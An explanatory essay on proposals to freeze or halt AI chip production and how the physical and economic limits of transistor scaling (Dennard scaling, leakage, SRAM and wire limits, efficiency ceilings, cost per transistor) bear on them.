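# Do the limits of transistor scaling make a deliberate hardware freeze easier or unnecessary?

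## What would a hardware freeze stop, and why does transistor scaling matter to it?

A hardware freeze is a deliberate, enforced stop to progress in computing hardware. The people who propose one fear that AI developers will build systems nobody can control. Building such systems takes enormous amounts of computing, which requires chips that very few factories can make, so governments could try to hold AI back by restricting those chips. Chip progress is already slowing without any policy, because making transistors smaller no longer brings the gains in speed, power and price that it did for decades. This slowdown might help the case for a freeze, remove the need for one, or barely affect the kind of progress that AI depends on.

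### Chips, fabs and Moore's law

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on its control electrode, the gate, determines whether current can flow through a channel of silicon. Circuits of these switches store data and do arithmetic, and a large modern chip holds tens of billions of them. Manufacturers build transistors on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, then cut it into chips. Lithography machines pattern the circuits by projecting light onto the wafer. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, puts the price of one machine at $200 million. The best AI chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes them.

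A fab is a factory that processes wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs the most advanced fabs and makes chips that other firms, such as Nvidia, design. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name like N3 or N2. The number once referred to a length in nanometres but no longer measures any physical feature.

An AI chip is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU. Developers use these chips to train a model, which sets its internal numbers (weights), and to run the finished model (inference). Training effort is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can do 990 trillion FLOPs per second in a 16-bit format.

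Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors manufacturers can economically put on a chip doubles about every two years. The word "economically" is often dropped, but it matters here. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was writing about costs in 1965. If a chip has too few components, each one carries a large share of the packaging cost, but if chips have too many, defects spoil too many of them. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between, and Moore saw that number doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

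The cost per transistor is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If the wafer cost stays the same while the count doubles every two years, the cost per transistor halves every two years and falls to one thirty-second of its starting value in a decade. If the wafer cost doubles along with the count, the cost per transistor stays the same. Transistor counts can therefore keep doubling, as Moore's law predicts, after the cost per transistor has stopped falling. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* ties the law to cheap processors made in increasingly expensive fabs, which states could regulate.

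### Why anyone would want computing power to stay scarce

Suppose training an AI with some dangerous capability takes a fixed amount of computing, which costs $1 billion today. Only a handful of companies and states can afford it. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training run will cost about $31 million in ten years, and thousands of organisations will be able to afford it, even without any new discoveries about AI. An agreement among today's few leading developers would become less effective as more outsiders became able to train such a system.

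Chip scarcity helps most at the training stage. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of superhuman AI. Anyone can copy the weights of the largest openly published models, which take up about a terabyte, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. A government that waits until a model has been trained therefore has to police small clusters of chips everywhere.

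Hardware also looks easier to control than ideas. The forum post *Bring "Ban faster SIMD semiconductors" into the Overton window* makes the point by comparison with nuclear weapons: the design of a GPT model fits on a napkin, and if 99% of researchers behave well the remaining 1% can still use it, whereas chipmaking needs supply chains that span continents. (SIMD chips apply one instruction to many numbers at once, as GPUs do.)

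Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. The billion-dollar example leaves this out because it holds the amount of computing fixed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, five years would cut the cost of the billion-dollar run to about $4 million on hardware that had not improved. In Barnett's limiting case, a single consumer GPU can train a dangerous model, and controlling chips no longer works. A freeze on hardware alone would therefore delay dangerous models, and the length of the delay would depend on how quickly algorithms improve.

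### Three kinds of freeze

People who call for a stop to chip progress can mean quite different things by it.

Under a node freeze, manufacturers introduce no new processes but keep using the ones they have. TSMC could keep making chips at N3 and N2, build more fabs of the same kind, and accept new designs from Nvidia or Google. AI chips might still move to a more advanced existing process, since their designers do not always use the newest one. When the treaty notes discussed below appeared, most AI chips used versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, although TSMC already sold a newer one.

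Governments already regulate chips by node. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says that TSMC stopped some deliveries in November 2026 after new US export rules singled out the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes, both about a decade old. Designers now have to prove that their chips comply. The drawback of regulating by node is that it affects every kind of chip made on that node, so the same rules also threaten supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars.

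A design freeze stops designers from introducing new AI chips on any process. Phone and laptop processors keep improving, and fabs can move to new nodes to make them. Manufacturers can still make the existing AI chips in greater numbers or more cheaply.

A production halt would stop all manufacturing of new AI chips. Developers could still train models on the existing chips and improve their software, but the stock would shrink as chips wore out. A halt is the most drastic of the three and the only one that would cap the world's total AI computing power.

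Cutting off chipmaking equipment would fall short of that. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, another forum post, points out that the European Union could block exports of ASML's EUV machines and the Zeiss optics inside them. The post concedes that AI chip production would not halt at once. Fabs would keep the machines they already own, and the block would affect them when they tried to expand.

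### What the proposals contain

The most detailed text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. Under the draft's main restriction, states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new international agency, and could do smaller ones freely. These ceilings are low compared with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

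To make the ceilings enforceable, the drafters would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. An unmonitored cluster of that size would need two years at full speed to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and about four years at a more realistic half speed. Faster chips would make the rule harder to enforce. The limit counts computing capacity, so if a chip were four times as fast as the H100, four would fill the allowance that sixteen fill now, and inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.

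Under the draft, chip production would stop only at plants that the agency could not monitor. The agency would track new AI chips from the fab through packaging and assembly to their final data centre. Member states could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not be presumed acceptable, and the agency would weigh the risk that the buyer later quits the treaty. The notes on If Anyone Builds It explain that an AI chip typically lasts a few years, while a fab can supply a country for many years after the country leaves the treaty. The notes also describe a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring or preventing smuggling proves infeasible. The drafters prefer to avoid this ban because the world would lose the benefits of using those chips in harmless applications.

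The article on research comes closest to a freeze. Its "restricted" subjects include advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips, which is close to a node freeze, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, which is close to a design freeze. Neither is certain to be a full freeze, because the agency would ban some restricted research and only monitor the rest. The article covers research, so it may not stop a fab from adopting a process that engineers had already finished.

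In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI present a version of the same plan for an academic audience. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with the same ceilings of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They call the research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but defend them because AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They also acknowledge that leaving chips in place would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain. They accept that risk to keep the benefits of current AI.

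Barnett asks for much less at present. The proposal is to track existing chips and use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production concentrated in a few places. Governments could then still impose a halt later if they decided they needed one.

Other advocates want the production halt itself. One version that circulated in 2026 would use controls on EUV exports and agreements with the fabs to end the manufacture and sale of new AI chips for data-centre training. Its premise is that outsiders can verify whether a fab is running, but not limits on software or on how owners use their chips. One objection is that enough chips may already exist to train something dangerous. A halt would still keep that stock from growing, and supporters are willing to accept a cost in the trillions of dollars.

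The most persistent campaigner for this approach is David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the non-profit Evitable. In the January 2026 op-ed *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, Krueger called for an end to the production of advanced AI chips and named TSMC and ASML as the companies to pressure. *A Radical Proposal* (2026), a summary by the site Creati.ai of what appears to be the same op-ed, adds a moratorium on next-generation lithography, meaning processes beyond about 2 nm or 1.4 nm. That would be a pure node freeze, but this detail is uncertain because it comes from one second-hand account and Krueger's later pieces focus on other targets.

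In April, Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* went further than a freeze and proposed getting rid of AI chips and the fabs that make them, with buyouts for the companies and payments to people who hand chips in. The proposal is partly meant to protect civil liberties. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, Krueger expects governments to drift toward mass surveillance to keep people from building it, and removing the chips would take away that reason for surveillance.

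By November the plan had changed again. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger described a "hardwired" pause, worked out with a team of 26 researchers. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and would instead make inference-only chips, which could run only approved models. Krueger says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Because the plan requires halting production of one kind of chip and designing another, a strict design freeze would block it.

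### Three theses about the slowdown

One view is that slow scaling makes a freeze easier. When each new node costs more and delivers less, fewer companies can afford to stay at the leading edge, and those that do have less to lose by stopping. Governments then need the consent of only a few firms and their host states. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, a halt to new production is feasible because the world has only a handful of advanced fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers, and nobody can currently build a covert fab that makes frontier chips. Krueger argues that phones and laptops have barely improved in a decade, so the public would lose little except AI if ten years of progress in AI hardware were undone. That is surely too strong, but people who no longer expect a much better computer every two years would probably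 miss the next node less.

Others could conclude that a freeze is unnecessary. The danger in the billion-dollar example came from falling prices. If the cost per transistor has stopped falling, and new transistors are only slightly faster and cooler than old ones, then hardware progress no longer makes a dangerous training run cheaper. Governments would get without a treaty what the MIRI drafters want to secure with inspectors, research bans and, as a last resort, force.

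The third possibility is that the slowdown only changes where the gains come from. AI developers need more arithmetic, and better transistors are only one way to get it. A designer can devote more of a chip to matrix operations, or use shorter number formats so that each operation needs less circuitry. Manufacturers can build more of the same chips, and programmers can make better use of each one. None of this requires a new node. If most recent progress in AI hardware came from these methods, a node freeze would stop only the gains that were already slowing, and the rest would continue. Such a freeze might be easy to agree on because manufacturers would give up so little.

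## Why did smaller transistors stop running faster and cooler, and how close are the physical limits?

For about three decades, as transistors shrank, they also switched faster and used less energy per switch. Engineers at IBM, led by Robert Dennard, explained why in 1974. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors have kept shrinking since then, but each generation is now only a little faster and more efficient than the last.

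### Dennard's rules

To change a signal from 0 to 1, a transistor pushes current into the wires and gates connected to it until they reach the chip's supply voltage. The time and energy this takes depend on their capacitance, the charge needed to raise their voltage by one volt.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when an engineer divides every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, and divides the voltage by k too. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same and electrons move through the channel as they did before. The other results follow in order:

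1. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
2. Current falls by k, because the channel is k times narrower and each strip of it carries as much current as before.
3. Delay is capacitance times voltage divided by current. All three fall by k, so the delay also falls by k.
4. Energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by k³.
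5. Power per circuit is voltage times current, so it falls by k².
6. The number of circuits in a given area rises by k², which exactly cancels the fall in power per circuit. Power per unit of area stays constant.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of k for one generation. At that value, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, they switch 1.4 times as fast, and each switch uses about 1/2.7 as much energy. The chip gives off no more heat than before. Five such generations would raise density 29-fold and speed more than fivefold, and cut the energy per switch by a factor of about 156.

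Manufacturers never followed the recipe exactly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s so that chips would work with the rest of the system. Designers also raised clock frequencies, the number of steps a chip takes per second, faster than transistor speed alone allowed, by having the chip do less work in each step. Chips therefore became hotter even while scaling was still working. The council reports that the performance of a single processor grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, while power climbed towards 130 watts, which it considered the limit for air cooling.

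### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to avoid slowing the transistor.

Below the threshold, though, a transistor still leaks. An energy barrier under the gate holds back most electrons, but heat gives a few enough energy to cross. The number that cross grows exponentially as the barrier gets lower. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor of this type leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts (mV) cut from the threshold. The 60 mV comes from the temperature and two constants of nature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce it.

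Suppose the threshold starts at 0.4 volts. One Dennard shrink with k = 1.4 lowers it by 114 mV, which multiplies the leakage per transistor by about 80. After a second shrink, each transistor leaks roughly 1,800 times as much as it did at the start, and the chip has four times as many transistors.

Leakage was negligible when Dennard's team wrote the rules, so it took many such increases before it mattered. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) places the turning point at the 90 nm generation, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts. By then leakage was a significant part of total power in the worst cases, and cutting the supply and threshold voltages further would have raised the total power needed for the same performance.

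Newer transistors get close to the 60 mV limit without passing it. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) reports about 70 mV for a set of new devices, some with silicon-germanium channels. Cooling would lower the limit, which is proportional to absolute temperature and drops to about 15 mV in liquid nitrogen. Dennard's 2006 paper discusses low-temperature operation as a possible direction, but refrigeration uses energy too.

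The insulator under the gate reached a separate limit. Dennard's rules make it k times thinner each generation, and by 2006 designers were using films about 1.15 nanometres thick, or only a few atoms. Electrons can tunnel through such a film without the energy to climb over the barrier, and the tunnelling current grows exponentially as the film gets thinner. Thompson, Packan and Bohr of Intel had warned of this in *MOS Scaling* when gates were still 100 nanometres long. From 2007 manufacturers switched to other insulating materials, which give the gate the same control over the channel with a thicker film. This largely fixed the leakage through the gate but did not change the 60 mV limit.

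Dennard's 2006 paper also gives rules for shrinking a transistor at constant voltage. These rules optimistically assume that speed still rises by the full factor k.

| Effect of one shrink, k = 1.4 | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Energy per switch | 2.7 times less | 1.4 times less |
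| Power per unit of area | unchanged | doubles |

Recent nodes deliver smaller gains than either column shows. Lapedus reports in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that TSMC's N2 offers 15% more speed or 30% less power than the node before it, and a little over 1.15 times the chip density. The speed and power gains are alternatives, whereas a Dennard shrink gave designers more speed and lower energy use together.

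### Stalled clocks, more cores and dark silicon

A chip whose power density doubles every generation soon overheats, so in the mid-2000s designers largely stopped raising clock frequencies. Nvidia's H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, a speed that desktop processors reached in the early 2000s.

Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Slower circuits can run at a lower voltage, and energy depends on the square of the voltage, so two cores at half speed can do the work of one fast core with less power. Dennard and colleagues projected in 2006 that, with a modest cut in voltage, a 32 nm chip could run four times as many cores as a 65 nm chip, each about 32% faster, for the same total power. Under the original scaling rules, each core would have been about twice as fast. Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work between them. AI relies on matrix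 arithmetic, which divides very well, so it lost less from the end of rising clock speeds than most software did.

Adding cores has limits too. If the number of transistors doubles but the power each uses falls by less than half, running them all would exceed the chip's power budget, so part of the chip, called dark silicon, has to stay off. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how much dark silicon to expect between the 45 nm and 8 nm nodes. They used the industry roadmap's forecast of 31% more speed and 35% less power per node, and a more cautious forecast of 6% and 23%. From data on real processors, they fitted curves for the minimum area and power a core needs to reach a given performance. They then compared arrangements of cores, including GPU-like designs with many simple cores, to find which would run a set of highly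 parallel programs fastest on a chip of fixed size and power.

Even with the roadmap's optimistic numbers, 21% of the chip would have to stay dark (powered off) at 22 nm, and more than half at 8 nm. The best designs would be 7.9 times as fast by 2024, whereas five doublings would have made them 32 times as fast. This is because, by the roadmap's figures, twice as many transistors, each using 35% less power, need 30% more power in total.

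*Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) disputed this conclusion. Instead of switching circuits off, designers can, for example, run more of the chip at a lower speed. Two of the original study's assumptions also don't hold for AI chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, more than five times the old air-cooling limit, so the power budget was not really fixed. And much of the chip consists of circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic, which do far more work per watt than the general-purpose cores in the study. For AI, the power constraint has mostly pushed designers towards specialised circuits and better cooling.

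### Why memory shrinks more slowly than logic

AI chips store numbers close to the logic circuits that use them, in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the same piece of silicon. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit while it has power, and the other two connect the loop to the wires used to read and write it.

An SRAM cell works only if its transistors match closely, but manufacturing always leaves small differences between them. In the designs of the mid-2000s, a transistor's channel held so few impurity atoms that a handful more or fewer shifted its threshold voltage. Rough edges have a similar effect. Logic tolerates some of this variation because a signal passes through many gates and the differences partly average out. A large chip has hundreds of millions of memory cells, and nearly every one has to work on its own. Designers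 therefore keep the cell's transistors larger, or its voltage higher, than logic would need. Dennard's 2006 paper described SRAM as unacceptably unstable at low voltage and predicted that further shrinking would make this worse.

Logic has also gained from tighter layouts, such as placing electrical contacts on top of gates instead of beside them. Engineers had already packed memory cells very tightly, which left less room for such savings.

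The size of TSMC's SRAM cell has barely changed in three generations. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that the cell measures 0.021 square micrometres at both the N5 and N3E nodes, although overall transistor density rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. In the article's hypothetical chip of 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, memory takes up 17.6% of the area at the older N16 node and 22.5% at N5. The share rises to nearly 30% at N3 because the logic shrinks while the memory stays the same size.

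At N2 the memory cell is still 0.021 square micrometres. TSMC's *Memory* gives a density 1.1 times that of the previous node, which engineers achieved largely by reducing the supporting circuitry around the cells. Intel's 18A process has the same cell size and the same density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025), so the difficulty of shrinking the cell is not unique to TSMC.

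Researchers are looking for ways around it. SemiAnalysis describes TSMC's work on placing DRAM, a denser type of memory, among the metal wiring layers above the transistors. According to the conference programme in EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025), TSMC has also built the world's smallest six-transistor SRAM cell, which it presented alongside work on stacking transistors. Both are research results, and neither has yet changed the memory designers can buy.

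### Wires and the cost of moving data

When data does not fit in on-chip memory, the chip has to fetch it from further away, which can take far more energy than the arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives rough energy figures for modern hardware. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all processors.) A 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, or quadrillionths of a joule. Sending one bit across the chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and reading one bit from external DRAM takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations, so an AI chip has to reuse each fetched number many times.

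Smaller transistors do little to speed up signals in long wires. Making a wire k times thinner in both width and height gives each millimetre k² times the resistance but hardly changes its capacitance. A short wire between neighbouring transistors also becomes k times shorter, so its delay stays about the same while the transistors around it get faster. A wire that crosses the whole chip does not get shorter, so its delay grows by a factor of k². In practice the resistance rises even faster, because electrons in very thin copper wires scatter off the surfaces. Designers can use thicker wires for long distances and add amplifiers along the way, but this takes more space and energy.

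Ho and colleagues found that wire capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in every industry roadmap from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation between the wires could lower it by at most a factor of four, and the best insulating materials are often too brittle to survive manufacturing.

### The thermodynamic floor

Better engineering could in principle reduce the problems caused by leakage, variability and wires. Thermodynamics sets a much lower but firmer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the circuit's entropy. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the circuit has to release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat or so per erased bit at room temperature.

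Switching a gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Ordinary chips cannot close the whole gap, because random thermal motion would constantly flip bits held by so little energy. Reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times the minimum. A reversible computer, which never erases information, could in principle go below Landauer's limit, but engineers have built such circuits only at very small scale.

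### An estimate of the ceiling

Ho and colleagues wanted to know how efficient a conventional chip could become if engineers optimised it for nothing else. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They chose 4-bit operations, about the lowest precision that seems usable for training neural networks, and gave each quantity a range from optimistic to pessimistic.

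| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches (and wires) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 300-transistor multiplier with 10% of it active, up to ten times the full multiplier |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | Today's value, down to a tenth of it |
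| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing between gates |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Laboratory and roadmap estimates; chips now use about 0.7 |

In theory, a transistor can work at 36 mV. The authors rejected this value because the gate would then change the current only about fourfold, and the error correction needed would probably cancel the energy savings. They also left out leakage. In an H100-sized chip of 80 billion transistors, older flat transistors would leak 520 watts, while finFETs, whose gate wraps around a raised channel, would leak about 0.01 watts.

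They then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that basis, the ceiling is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

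The authors estimate that the energy efficiency of GPUs has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, counting from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2043, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 2037 to 2049. The estimated limit applies only to conventional digital chips with separate memory and logic. It doesn't cover analogue, optical or reversible computing, or chips that compute inside their memory, so a change of technology could take efficiency beyond it.

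### Will practical limits bind first?

Optimists about chip scaling point out that people have announced the end of Moore's law for decades, while transistor density kept doubling about every two and a half years. They also see plenty of physical room for more transistors. Around 2020, the industry projected densities of about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, roughly 20 times that of the GPUs then on sale. If manufacturers could stack 100 such layers, a block of silicon 3 centimetres square and 4 millimetres thick would hold about 100 trillion transistors, over a thousand times as many as an H100. Each transistor would still take up the space of about two billion atoms. Flash memory chips already have more than 100 layers, so stacking on that scale is not absurd.

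This argument is about the number of transistors, but AI chips are limited by power. If density doubles and the energy per operation stays the same, a chip running at the same speed must either produce twice as much heat in the same area or keep half its transistors switched off. Optimists reasonably reply that most chips run well above their most efficient speed, so designers could use more transistors at lower clock rates, and that liquid channels inside the stack could carry away more heat. But slowing the clock saves energy per operation only until the voltage reaches the lowest level at which the circuits are reliable, and better cooling does not reduce the electricity bill.

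Industry roadmaps suggest that chips will reach practical limits long before physical ones. The 2022 edition projected that the spacing between gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, the voltage would fall to about 0.6 volts, and wire capacitance would not improve at all. In the wire half of the model by Ho and colleagues, those changes make a chip about 1.7 times as efficient over 15 years. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would require far lower voltages, much shorter wires or much leaner circuits than anyone has scheduled. The optimists are probably right about what physics permits, but we can infer little from that about what fabs will be able to sell in the 2030s.

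### What a finite ceiling means for a freeze

The physical limit on chip efficiency is too far away to replace a freeze, because inspectors would lose track of small clusters well before chips reached it. The central estimate puts that limit at about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored draw about 11 kilowatts, which is hard to hide in a flat. At the limit, the same computing power would need about 54 watts, roughly what a laptop charger supplies.

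The ceiling sets a minimum price for computing, because every operation needs some electricity. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000 at US industrial rates. In a billion-dollar training run with those proportions, electricity accounts for around $90 million. If chips became free and reached the ceiling, the electricity for the same run would cost less than $500,000. Many people could still afford a dangerous training run at that price.

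The ceiling limits how much computing can be done per joule, so a company can still increase its total computing by buying more chips and electricity.

A node freeze would keep transistors and wires at their current dimensions, which would put most of the factor of 200 out of reach. Designers could still remove waste. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs, and that much of the excess goes to control circuits and other functions. They are unsure how much of this overhead a working chip could do without.

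## Have transistors stopped getting cheaper?

For decades, each new process made transistors cheaper as well as smaller. The cost per transistor fell much more slowly after about 2012, and some people in the industry believe it stopped falling. The dispute has lasted so long because foundries, which make chips for other companies, keep their costs secret.

### Working out the cost

Only transistors on working chips count, so the formula includes the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work:

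cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (transistors per wafer × yield)

Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, uses an equivalent formula to explain how fast the cost of a transistor used to fall. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years and halved the area of a transistor. Each node made a wafer more expensive to process, but manufacturers occasionally switched to larger wafers, which brought the cost per unit of area back down. If the cost per unit of area stays constant, halving a transistor's area every three years cuts its cost by 21% a year. From the mid-1990s, nodes arrived every two years, which raised the rate to almost 30%.

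Manufacturers last switched to larger wafers, 300 mm across, around 2002. They expected to move to 450 mm at the 22 nm node, but never did. Since then, higher density and better yields have had to offset the whole increase in processing costs.

With TSMC's newest process, N2, a higher wafer price can cancel out the gain in density. TechNode (2025) reported a price of about $30,000 for an N2 wafer, against $25,000 to $27,000 for a 3 nm one. If a 3 nm wafer costs $26,000 and 60 of its 75 chips work, each with 100 billion transistors, the buyer gets 6 trillion working transistors at $4.33 per billion. N2 fits about 15% more transistors into the same area, so 60 working chips would contain 6.9 trillion, at almost the same cost of $4.35 per billion. If more defects left only 50 working chips, the cost would rise to $5.22 per billion.

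The result is sensitive to the price of a 3 nm wafer, which TSMC does not publish. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* put it at about $18,500. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes $17,000 to $22,000. As a rough check, dividing TSMC's disclosed 2025 revenue from 3 nm wafers by SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number shipped gives about $21,600 each. At that price, a transistor on a $30,000 N2 wafer costs about 20% more than one on a 3 nm wafer.

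### Did the decline stop at 28 nm?

The best-known claim that transistors stopped getting cheaper comes from Or-Bach (2014), in *28 nm*. Or-Bach argued that manufacturers could keep fitting more transistors on a chip, but not at a lower cost per transistor, and that in most cases the same chip would cost more on a newer node. Below 28 nm, manufacturers had to expose some layers several times to print the finest patterns, which added steps and cost. Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking circuits in three dimensions, and so had a commercial interest in the end of ordinary shrinking.

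Flamm lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the many foundry customers with similar complaints, and notes that Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node and kept their graphics chips at 28 nm from 2011 to 2016. According to figures from the consultancy Linley Group, cited in Communications of the ACM, a dollar bought 20 million transistors at 28 nm in 2012 and would buy 19 million at 16 nm in 2015. *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Or-Bach, 2016) reports that Samsung said in a 2016 slide that 28 nm would have the lowest cost per transistor of any node. Samsung's statement is stronger evidence than a customer's complaint, because Samsung sold newer nodes and had little to gain from making it.

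Many of the charts in circulation came from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy that predicted costs would rise with each new generation of finFETs. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM criticised them in a keynote at IEDM, a leading conference on transistor technology. McLellan (2016) reports in *Moore's Law at 50* that Yeric traced all the pessimistic charts to a single IBS report, which was based on a model because foundries publish so little. Yeric added that forecasters often judge a node by its early results and underestimate how much yields will improve.

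Milind Shah of Google returned to the question at the same conference in 2023. Each new generation used to cut the cost of a transistor by 30%. According to Shah's slide, which Or-Bach quotes, this decline stalled at 28 nm and the cost has been flat since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the accompanying chart, in which the cost of 100 million gates stays level or rises after 28 nm. Google designs its own AI chips, so it has good reason to know what foundries charge, but neither article gives the wafer prices behind the chart. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* also dates the levelling-off to around 2012. Its chart comes from a presentation by Qualcomm, another foundry customer, and ends in 2016.

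Intel, by contrast, argued that its cost per transistor was still falling. *Moore's Law* (Holt, 2016) splits that cost into the cost per unit of area and the area per transistor. Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, accepted that the cost per unit of area was rising faster than before but argued that density was rising faster still. Flamm read from a 2015 Intel chart that the cost per unit of area rose by 29% between the 22 nm and 14 nm nodes, while the cost per transistor fell by 38%.

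Intel had shown its investors a different history in 2012. If the cost per transistor at 90 nm is set to 100, the cost at 22 nm is 11 in the 2012 chart and 26 in the 2015 chart. The yearly decline slows from about 30% to 18% in the 2012 chart but speeds up at the newest nodes in the 2015 chart. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from counting transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density, which leaves out the extra space that complex wiring needs. Intel's series is therefore weak evidence that costs kept falling at the old pace.

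Both sides may still have described their own costs correctly, because the cost of a chip depends heavily on production volume. To print a chip, a fab needs a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. Flamm reports that a set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. A $14 million set adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer if the designer orders 5,000 wafers, but only $28 if the designer orders 500,000. Intel was selling perhaps 300 to 400 million processors a year, so masks added little to the cost of each one. They added much more for designers with small orders, many of whom stayed on older nodes.

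Today's big AI chip designers are closer to Intel's position. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and only a few dozen of these chips fit on a wafer. At that volume, masks and design work add little to the cost of each chip, although most of these designers also pay a foundry's profit margin.

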